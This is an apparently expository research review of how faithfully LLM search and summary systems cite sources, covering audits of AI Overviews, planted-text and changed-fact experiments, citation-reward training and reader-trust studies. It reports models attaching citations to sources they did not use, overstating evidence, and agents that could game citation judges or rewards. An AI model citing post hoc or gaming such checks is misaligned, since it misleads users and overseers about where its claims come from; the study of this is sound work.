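|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All readable pages cited in the overview | 89.0% of claims |
| Webb | Short factual questions with known answers | The fragments of pages that Google's links highlight | 67% of claims |
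| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Only the pages attached to each statement | 47.1% of statements, or 56.7% after correction |

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September. The correction in the table allows for a judge that was stricter than people. On 100 statements that people had also checked, the judge accepted 76.1 per cent of those that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9 per cent of the others (its specificity). The standard formula is:

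corrected share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

With so few checked statements, the corrected share could be anywhere from 45 to 69 per cent, all of it far below 89 per cent.

Health was the best-supported category in the trending searches, with support for 94.8 per cent of claims (though from only 74 overviews), so the subject of the questions does not explain the gap. The health audit's questions were longer, with a median of 31 words, and its rule about attached pages was stricter, which could matter a lot. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims were supported by another page cited in the same response rather than the one beside the claim. Agnoli and colleagues also found that 20.8 per cent of all statements in the overviews were factual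 claims with no citation, which the support rate excludes.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews that the AI company Oumi carried out for the New York Times. About 91 per cent of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported. Oumi could compare 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89 to 94 per cent, while fully supported correct answers fell from 52 to 38 per cent, so a better model does not necessarily bring better citations. Google objected that the questions did not resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

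A cited page can also support a false claim. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the New York Times report on this audit, describes an overview that gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. The museum opened in 1986. One of the three cited pages, from Wikipedia, listed both years.

### Research reports and overstated claims

Other work from 2026 covers systems that read many pages and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether the pages supported the claims. Models did worst on the last test, and their results on it fell as they searched more, while results on the other two stayed stable. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations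 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search.

Citations can also go wrong when one agent passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three such systems. In two of them, the main problem was unsupported statements early on and citation errors later.

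S2 does mention a saving of £400,000, so the library summary's fault is subtler than a missing or false source. Singha Roy and colleagues call a similar fault "smoothing", where a conclusion has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. To find it, they use one agent to collect evidence for a claim and another to look for evidence that contradicts or limits it. A model then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For the library summary, the second agent should find the audit.

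On one set of research questions, the share of claims scoring 3 or more was 27 per cent for GPT Sol 5.6, 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. The scores involve judgement, and a human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the scores of 3 or more. Giving Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of its sources and telling it to match its claims to the evidence reduced the problem, with the share falling from 61 to 25 per cent. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

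Singha Roy and colleagues also cite a 2025 test of ten LLMs on scientific texts, in which Peters and Chin-Yee found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly.

Columbia Journalism Review ran a different test on news. Its March 2025 report, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, said that eight AI search tools often failed to identify the article an excerpt came from and sometimes invented links. None of the 2026 audits checks citations in summaries of a single news article that the user supplies. The error rates above may be too high for that task, which should be easier because the system does not have to find the source. However, a summary of one article can omit an attribution such as "its leader said" just as easily as a summary of many.

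### Support without use

All these audits compare a finished text with its cited pages, so they can't show whether the model copied a claim from the page, remembered it from training or read it somewhere else. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that a noticeable share of claims had support only in search results that the response did not cite, so a list of citations can omit pages the model might have used. Webb acknowledges that outsiders can't know exactly what text Google feeds to Gemini for an overview.

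In the health audit, the cited pages may sometimes have mattered little. On physician-written criteria for accuracy and completeness, overviews without sources earned 40.4 per cent of the available points and those with sources earned 39.2 per cent. Among the overviews with sources, those with better-supported statements did not score higher. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mostly on its training, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. The web pages might also be out of date. Their data can't separate these explanations, and they say this would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without the retrieved pages.

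## Whether the model used the source it cites

Researchers can test whether a model used a source by changing the documents and watching what happens to the statement or to its citation.

### Support and influence

Wallat and colleagues define citation faithfulness with three conditions. If s is a statement and A is the set of documents that the system retrieved, citing document a for s is faithful when:

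- a belongs to A
- a supports s
- a causally influenced s

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin". Document 1 says that Berlin is the capital, and Document 2 says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The table shows the four combinations of support and influence. The example in the lower left cell is invented.

| | The cited document influenced the answer | The answer came from memory |
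|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The model read the answer in Document 1 and cites it. | The model already knew the answer and cites Document 1 because it agrees. |
| It doesn't support the answer | The model inferred the answer from a document saying that the German parliament meets in Berlin, and cites that. | The model already knew the answer and cites Document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears in it. |

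Only the upper left cell describes a faithful citation, and both cells on the right describe post-rationalization. Readers can open the document to check whether it supports the statement (the rows), but that won't show them whether the model used it (the columns).

A citation can correctly identify where a figure came from and still not count as faithful, because the definition also requires the source to support the claim. For example, if a judge decided that S2 doesn't support the unqualified claim that closing the library will save £400,000, the citation of S2 would fall in the lower left cell.

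Wallat and colleagues suggest testing whether a model behaves as it should if its citation is faithful. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the statement, or make the model rely on other evidence or its memory. Adding irrelevant text should not move the citation. Their experiment tests the effect of adding irrelevant text.

### Copying words from the answer into another passage

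The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. A search system supplied five passages of about 100 tokens for each question. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers the question with citations.
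2. A program copies a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

A few words without context are not evidence, so Wallat and colleagues treat a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

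| Passage that received the copied words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for other information | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of tests in which Command R+ cited a passage after words were planted in it, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The 12 per cent for random passages is likewise a share of tests, 116 of the 936 in which the old statement appeared again in the new answer.

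Cohere's template may also have encouraged post-rationalization. It had the model predict which documents were relevant and which to cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with citations. The model had therefore written a complete answer before it attached any citation to a particular statement.

### A control without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about the actor. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

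Some citations might move even without planted words, because changing the passages can have effects of its own. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate, measured on the same passages without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The table gives the attributable rates for the Qwen model on four sets of questions.

| Dataset | Words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage | Words planted in a random passage |
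|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

For passages that were retrieved but not cited, the control rate is necessarily zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the researchers set the model to always choose the most probable token, so it would write its original answer again. For random passages, they had to measure the control rate. The models cited an unaltered random passage in 17 of 7,625 tests.

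The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The raw rates there, 79 to 90 per cent, overstate post-rationalization because they include citations of the passage anywhere in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the old answer cited, so the control rate was 100 per cent. On NQ, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 tests with the planted words and in all 69 without them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rates fell to between 10.6 and 19.7 per cent, with almost no such citations in the control. Wallat and colleagues say that they checked citations for the planted statement itself, so this artefact need not affect their 55 per cent.

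The low rate on RAGTruth remains unexplained. RAGTruth's passages come from the web instead of Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but the experiment can't show which difference matters. A model's rate can change from one set of questions to another.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which were trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch followed the planted words about as often as the original model, while R-Search followed them slightly more often on all four datasets. The difference between R-Search and the original model was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 5.9 against 2.9 per cent.

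That is unsurprising, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, although they were trained to search for themselves. This mismatch may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 per cent for the original model.

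### Why one study found 57 per cent and the other 14

Both studies used Natural Questions, so the type of question doesn't explain the difference between 57 and 14 per cent for relevant but uncited passages. Nearly everything else differed:

- **Model.** Command R+ is about 15 times the size of the Qwen model and had special training in citation.
- **Retrieval.** Wallat and colleagues used a second program to pick the best five of 30 search results, while Khan and Bhuyan took the top five from a keyword search.
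- **Planted words.** Command R+ marks the exact words that a citation covers, and Wallat and colleagues planted those. Qwen has no such feature, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most characters.
- **Filtering.** Wallat and colleagues calculated their rates from answers in which the old statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan kept every test, having found that the chosen words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even with nothing planted.
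- **Citation format.** Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, while Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence.

Filtering can't account for most of the gap. The old statement reappeared in 63 to 70 per cent of Wallat and colleagues' tests. Even if the model had followed the planted words in none of the other tests, the rate across all tests would be 36 to 40 per cent instead of 57, still well above 14.

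The citation format may matter more. Command R+ could add the altered passage beside its original source, but Qwen had to drop the original source to cite the altered one. The two models' rates for random passages were close, at 12 and 10.8 per cent, so the gap concerns relevant passages, which a model might reasonably add as a further source. No one has tested this explanation.

### What a moved citation shows

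A citation that moves shows that matching words can determine where the model puts the marker, but not that the original statement came from memory.

Suppose a model's summary of the library article cites S2 for "will save £400,000 a year", and a tester adds those words to S5, the sentence about the library closing in March. If the citation moves to S5, the model is probably choosing its citations by matching words. But the council is invented, so the model can't have remembered the figure and must have taken it from the article. S2 may have been the true source originally, even if the model cited it for a poor reason.

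The added text may also have turned the altered passage into a real source. Once the cartoon summary mentions both the Joker and "Heath Ledger plays the", the model could be citing it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer.

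A citation that does not change when text is planted also does not prove that the model used the source. A model might name the actor who played the Joker from memory and still cite the right article every time. The planted-text rates are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of statements that come from memory.

An experiment on a model's internal state also suggests that citing can depend on simple matching. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each with a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed how likely the model was to start a citation rather than end the sentence.

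One question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", and the document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected whether the model cited the document. The question was worded the same in both runs, so this state apparently recorded that "Uganda" had also appeared in the document. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

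van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside answering. In support of this, they could restore more than 90 per cent of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components by a fifth, with little effect on the answers. But they did not trace how the model produced the answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. Their main experiment also had only one document, which means that it concerned whether to cite and not which source to choose.

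### Changing a fact in the source

A more direct test of memory is to change the fact and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly dates:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. A program finds a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles.
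3. The model answers again.
4. If the new answer contains the false number, the researchers conclude that it came from the passages. If it contains the original number, they conclude that it came from memory.

Qwen2.5-7B repeated the date when the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. But when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it answered 1037, the original date, and still cited two of them.

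| Model | Share of tested claims that came from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave a citation for 89 to 100 per cent of their claims from memory. This is close to the rate for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory.

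These percentages depend on how far the date was moved. The table covers changes of 18 to 40 years. When the date was moved by only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. When it was moved by 120 to 200 years, the rate rose to 16.3 and 17.6 per cent. It is reasonable for a model to rely on its memory to reject an absurd date, so the results for small changes are the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

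Qwen2.5-14B often detected the changes. In 140 answers it repeated the false number but also gave the true one and included a comment that the source seemed wrong. The researchers count these answers as claims from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent.

An earlier version of the test overstated how often models answered from memory, because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage could say "2029" under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read the correct year in the title appeared to have remembered it. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

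The test also can't fully explain the original answer, because a passage and the model's memory may both contribute when they agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. So it often relied on a source for values it could produce without one, and a model's ability to recall a fact doesn't show that it didn't use the source.

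### Why ordinary checks miss these cases

Abbas and colleagues tried to identify which claims came from the model's memory without changing the passages and asking the model again. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, the random-deletion method, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed number, and averaged 0.79.

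Deletion does badly here because it only measures how much a passage raised the probability of the claim. It doesn't test whether the model would rely on the passage or its memory if the two conflicted.

Even the researchers' own detector, one of the two best methods, was too inaccurate to use for warnings. At most 45 per cent of the claims it flagged had come from memory, because such claims are uncommon.

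Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim did no better than guessing at separating answers that used the source from answers given from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, since a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in their experiment the cited passages no longer contained the number in the claim, and four entailment models still failed to separate the two groups. At least part of the failure is therefore due to checkers that fail to detect a wrong date.

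### Sources that shaped the output without a citation

Citations can also omit documents that mattered. In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two documents. *ProvenAI* then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations, while one of the cited documents had little influence. This is a single example, and the effect looks larger than it would if only changes to the answer counted as influence.

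Uncited influence is easier to see when a model searches several times. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) asked an agent which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. Its first search found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent then searched for her name and found the answer. It needed the first passage to know whom to look up, but that passage doesn't support the final answer.

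To measure how common this is, they ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on 1,000 questions that each require facts from more than one article. They deleted one document the agent had read at a time, replaying the rest of the search after each deletion. They then used a combined score to measure the effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps. In 35.7 per cent of 23,322 cases, deletion made this score worse even though the document alone didn't help a separate reader answer the question.

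That percentage needs careful interpretation because only 3.3 per cent of the documents helped the separate reader at all, so nearly every document whose deletion did harm fell into this group automatically. A version that used search-engine scores in place of the reader gave 27.2 per cent, but excluded more than half of the cases. On average, deleting a document also made the final answers slightly better, so many of the effects may reflect how easily a search changes course rather than how much the agent needed the document. That is still influence, but a weaker finding than the Lingle example suggests. The study did not score citations, so it doesn't show how many of these documents went uncited.

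The passage about Lingle would not be a faithful citation for a claim about her party under Wallat and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't mention the party. Even a complete list of faithful citations would therefore omit the passage. A reader who wants to know everything that shaped an answer also needs a record of the search.

The same can happen in a summary of one article. A model might write "which its leader says will save £400,000 a year" and cite only S2, even though it included "its leader says" because the audit in S4 cast doubt on the figure. Deleting S4 and generating the summary again several times would show whether "its leader says" disappears.

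Search logs can show some of the pages that a model visited but didn't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92 per cent of answers. But a visit doesn't prove that a page influenced the answer, and the logs may be incomplete. OpenAI's logs, for example, seemed to list few pages beyond those the model cited.

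In larger systems, the model that writes the report may never read the cited pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a system in which the writing model works from a plan, other agents' research notes and a numbered list of links. A page can influence the report only through what another agent wrote about it, so a test of whether the page was used would have to follow the information through each step.

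### Training models to cite what influenced them

If deletion can measure influence, it can also supply a reward for better citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use this reward for a statement r, a source text C and the cited sentences E:

reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

This score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so the statement's probability given the full text cancels out. A citation scores well if the statement is likely when the model has only the cited sentences and unlikely when it has only the rest of the text.

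In the earlier table for the five-sentence library article, the savings clause had a log-probability of −2.5 with S2 alone and −9.0 without S2, so citing S2 scores −2.5 − (−9.0) = 6.5. The clause had a log-probability of −1.6 without S4. If its log-probability with S4 alone were −9.5, citing S4 would score −9.5 − (−1.6) = −7.9, so the method would rank S2 well above S4.

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sources. For each statement, they generated ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the better citations, so that it could produce them directly.

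| Version | Citation score over five datasets | Score on GovReport summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84.5 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 89.3 |
| Trained on the preferences | 77.9 | 89.1 |
| Both | 79.1 | 89.2 |

GovReport consists of long government reports to summarise, so the gain extends to summaries. The citations with the highest reward tended to be slightly longer, so the training included random extra sentences to balance the lengths. Without them, the model learned to cite more text, and its score on one question-answering dataset fell below its starting score.

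GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The scores show that rewarding influence improves citation correctness, but they don't measure whether the citations became more faithful. Deleting the cited sentences in new documents and comparing the effect before and after training would test this directly. Planting matching words in other sentences would show whether the trained model had also become less sensitive to them.

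The reward is also weak when the model already knows a fact. Deleting any source then has little effect, so every possible citation may receive a similar reward, yet the method still tends to choose one. Abbas and colleagues tested versions of the reward's two parts, which averaged only 0.59 and 0.67 at distinguishing claims based on memory from claims based on the passages.

SelfCite's selection step also changes only the citations, not the statements. It can help a model cite what it used, but it doesn't make the model rely more on its sources.

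Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, adding their planted-text test to reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever a citation moves to the altered passage. The penalty would discourage crude word matching, but it might also teach the model to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage while still answering from memory. A developer would need to check for that separately by changing facts in the sources.

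Other training methods reward an agent for supporting its claims with citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards a research agent when its citations lead to real entries in its collection of sources and another model judges that the cited text supports the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a judge to check whether an uncited claim needs a citation and whether cited text is relevant. An agent could satisfy all of these judges by remembering a claim and then finding a source that supports it well.

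In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 24 billion parameters to cite a source sentence for each claim in a summary. They used more than 22,000 synthetic examples in five languages and checked them in several stages. The citations should make a summary easier to verify.

### Summaries and newer models

No published study appears to have applied the planted-text or changed-fact tests to citations in summaries, or to any of the leading models of 2026. Command R+, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024. The largest Qwen model made claims from memory more often than the smallest, and this rise might continue in much larger models. But Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size alone does not reliably predict the rate.

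*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is closer in its task and models. It asked 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to summarise documents in one sentence, and also tried an instruction to report only what the document states. Its prompts did not ask for citations, so it tests whether a summary follows its source, but not whether a link points to the right source.

A model may summarise a famous book partly from memory, so a test for summaries should use both famous texts and texts the model can't have seen in training. It should also examine the content and the citation separately.

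For the library article, a tester could change £400,000 to £430,000 in S2 and generate 20 summaries. If they all give the new figure, the figure came from the article. In a separate run with the original S2, the tester could add "the closure will save" to S5, without the amount. If the citation moved to S5, which still couldn't supply the £400,000, that would show that the model had matched the words and named the wrong source.

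## How citations and highlights change readers' judgement of credibility

Readers judge a summary by the text, links and perhaps coloured words on the screen, because they can't change a fact in a source and run the model again. Researchers have tested how these features affect readers, mostly with answers to questions rather than summaries. Many of the experiments measured how much people trusted a text, but not whether that trust was justified.

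### Trust and discernment

Discernment is how much more a reader trusts accurate summaries than inaccurate ones. The invented figures below show how often readers accept each kind of summary under three designs.

| Design | Accurate summaries accepted | Inaccurate summaries accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Design A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Design B | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

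Design A raises trust by 10 points but leaves discernment unchanged, because readers become more willing to believe everything. Design B lowers average trust from 60 to 57.5 per cent but greatly improves discernment. Design A would score higher on a survey that measured only trust in the summaries.

More trust can be a good result when most summaries are accurate. If nine in ten are accurate, readers judge correctly 68 per cent of the time without citations, 76 per cent with A and 73.5 per cent with B. If only half are accurate, they judge correctly 60 per cent of the time both with A and without citations, and 67.5 per cent with B. The better design therefore depends on how often the summaries are wrong and how harmful it is to believe a wrong one.

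### References and ratings of trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report an experiment they ran in spring 2024 with 4,927 people in the United States. Everyone read the same nine texts, taken from Google's AI Overviews. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the others were about inflation, jobs, vaccines and climate change. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each text was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings.

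The study randomly assigned people to six groups. One group saw the plain text and knew that an AI had written it. The table compares the other five groups with that one.

| What the group saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The text with clickable references | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| The text with coloured highlights for well or poorly supported statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |
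| The text with the share of users who found such responses helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| The text after a note on how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| The text presented as an ordinary search result, not written by AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |

References raised trust, but by less than a tenth of a point. Li and Aral randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times, and about 3 per cent of those reassignments produced an effect at least that large. By the same test, the difference in trust between AI text and an ordinary search result could easily be due to chance.

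Li and Aral tested invalid references by replacing one link in each response and leaving the rest alone. In five of the seven responses, the new link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link, which is not statistically significant. This evidence is narrower than the claim in their abstract that references increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated, because the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every reference were invented.

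One of the texts, Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation, included measures against *deflation* and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison of valid and invalid links because its original reference was already wrong. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust, so a reference to an article about the opposite problem made people trust a faulty answer more. The vaccine answer also contained an error, but references had no significant effect on trust in it.

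In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, the researchers cut them to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some of the people shown citations got links from other participants' questions, so a question about the moon might come with a link about cooking.

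Ding and colleagues found that average trust in answers was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Their analysis doesn't establish their claim that even random citations raised trust. In their statistical model, having citations added 0.39 points and their being random subtracted 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13 that was not tested for significance. The only direct comparison between random citations and none was limited to answers whose random citations people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73.

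The analysis also treated 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so all its results are less certain than they appear. A cautious reading is that relevant citations raised trust and irrelevant ones raised it little, if at all.

Even the relevant citations were post-rationalizations by design. GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and a program then searched Google for the answer's text and attached the top results. People still trusted the answers more when they came with these links.

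### Sources and the rejection of wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people decided as well as how they felt. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, each with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column below measures discernment as agreement with correct answers minus agreement with wrong ones.

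| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was correct | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without any help, readers' discernment was negative because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the correct ones. Adding sources improved discernment by about 16 points, as readers agreed more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation beside the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

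People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. The wrong answer about Brazil, for example, was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the other two experiments comes from what the researchers measured. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. It also raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet fewer of them agreed with Theta. Researchers who collected only ratings would have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

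The tasks also differed. Each of Theta's questions had one right answer, and the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so opening one could settle the question. Li and Aral's experiment included questions that opening a link could not settle, such as the effect of gun control on crime. Ding and colleagues did not record whether GPT-4's answers were right, so the extra trust may have been justified. Checking was also limited in their experiment because pointing at a citation showed the page's address but not its contents.

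The sources in Kim and colleagues' study helped readers because they contradicted the wrong answers, so the benefit may not extend to every fault in a summary. In the library example, the cited sentence S2 repeats the disputed £400,000, so opening it might only make a reader more confident.

### How often people open the sources

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. Participants opened a source for 26 per cent of the responses that included sources. They were no more likely to do so when Theta was wrong, which suggests that they couldn't tell when checking was most needed.

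How often readers check sources can depend heavily on the setting. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud to a researcher while using ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 64 per cent of cases. Knowing that someone is watching probably makes people more careful. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues pointed at a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10 per cent. Of the 101 people given five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 given only one. More citations may therefore encourage checking even if they don't increase trust.

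Li and Aral counted all clicks on a page, including clicks on the rating scales, so we can't tell from their data how often people opened references. The group with references made about 0.33 more clicks per page than the group with plain text and spent about six seconds longer on each page. Even if every extra click had opened a reference, people would have opened only about one for every three answers. All these figures come from experiments, and people reading for their own purposes may check more or less often.

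Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, which would mean that people check because they already have doubts. But a useless link could also create doubts. The researchers did not assign people at random to check, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. However, trust in later answers did not fall significantly after someone had checked a random link.

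The evidence that checking helps has the same problem, because people who open sources may simply be more careful. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5 per cent for people who had no sources. An experimenter could test whether opening a source itself helps by requiring half of the participants, chosen at random, to open one before they answer.

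People who opened a source still agreed with Theta's wrong answers 63 per cent of the time. They may have skimmed the page or opened one that didn't address the point.

### Explanations that argue for or against an answer

Two studies from 2026 tested written explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had studied the subjects, but most couldn't solve such hard problems themselves. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

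The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long "reasoning trace" before answering. One group saw only the answers, and four others saw them with different explanations. The table adds discernment to the published figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
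| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, all four explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than no explanation did, and the full reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided arguments. These results don't support the sharp contrast the paper draws when it concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their discernment. The trace led people to accept more correct answers, while the two-sided arguments also led them to reject more wrong ones. The two-sided version would therefore be preferable where believing a wrong answer is especially harmful.

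Even these comparisons are uncertain, because each group had 25 people. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on the difference in discernment between two groups is roughly 20 points. The gap between 6.2 and 21.0 could be due to chance.

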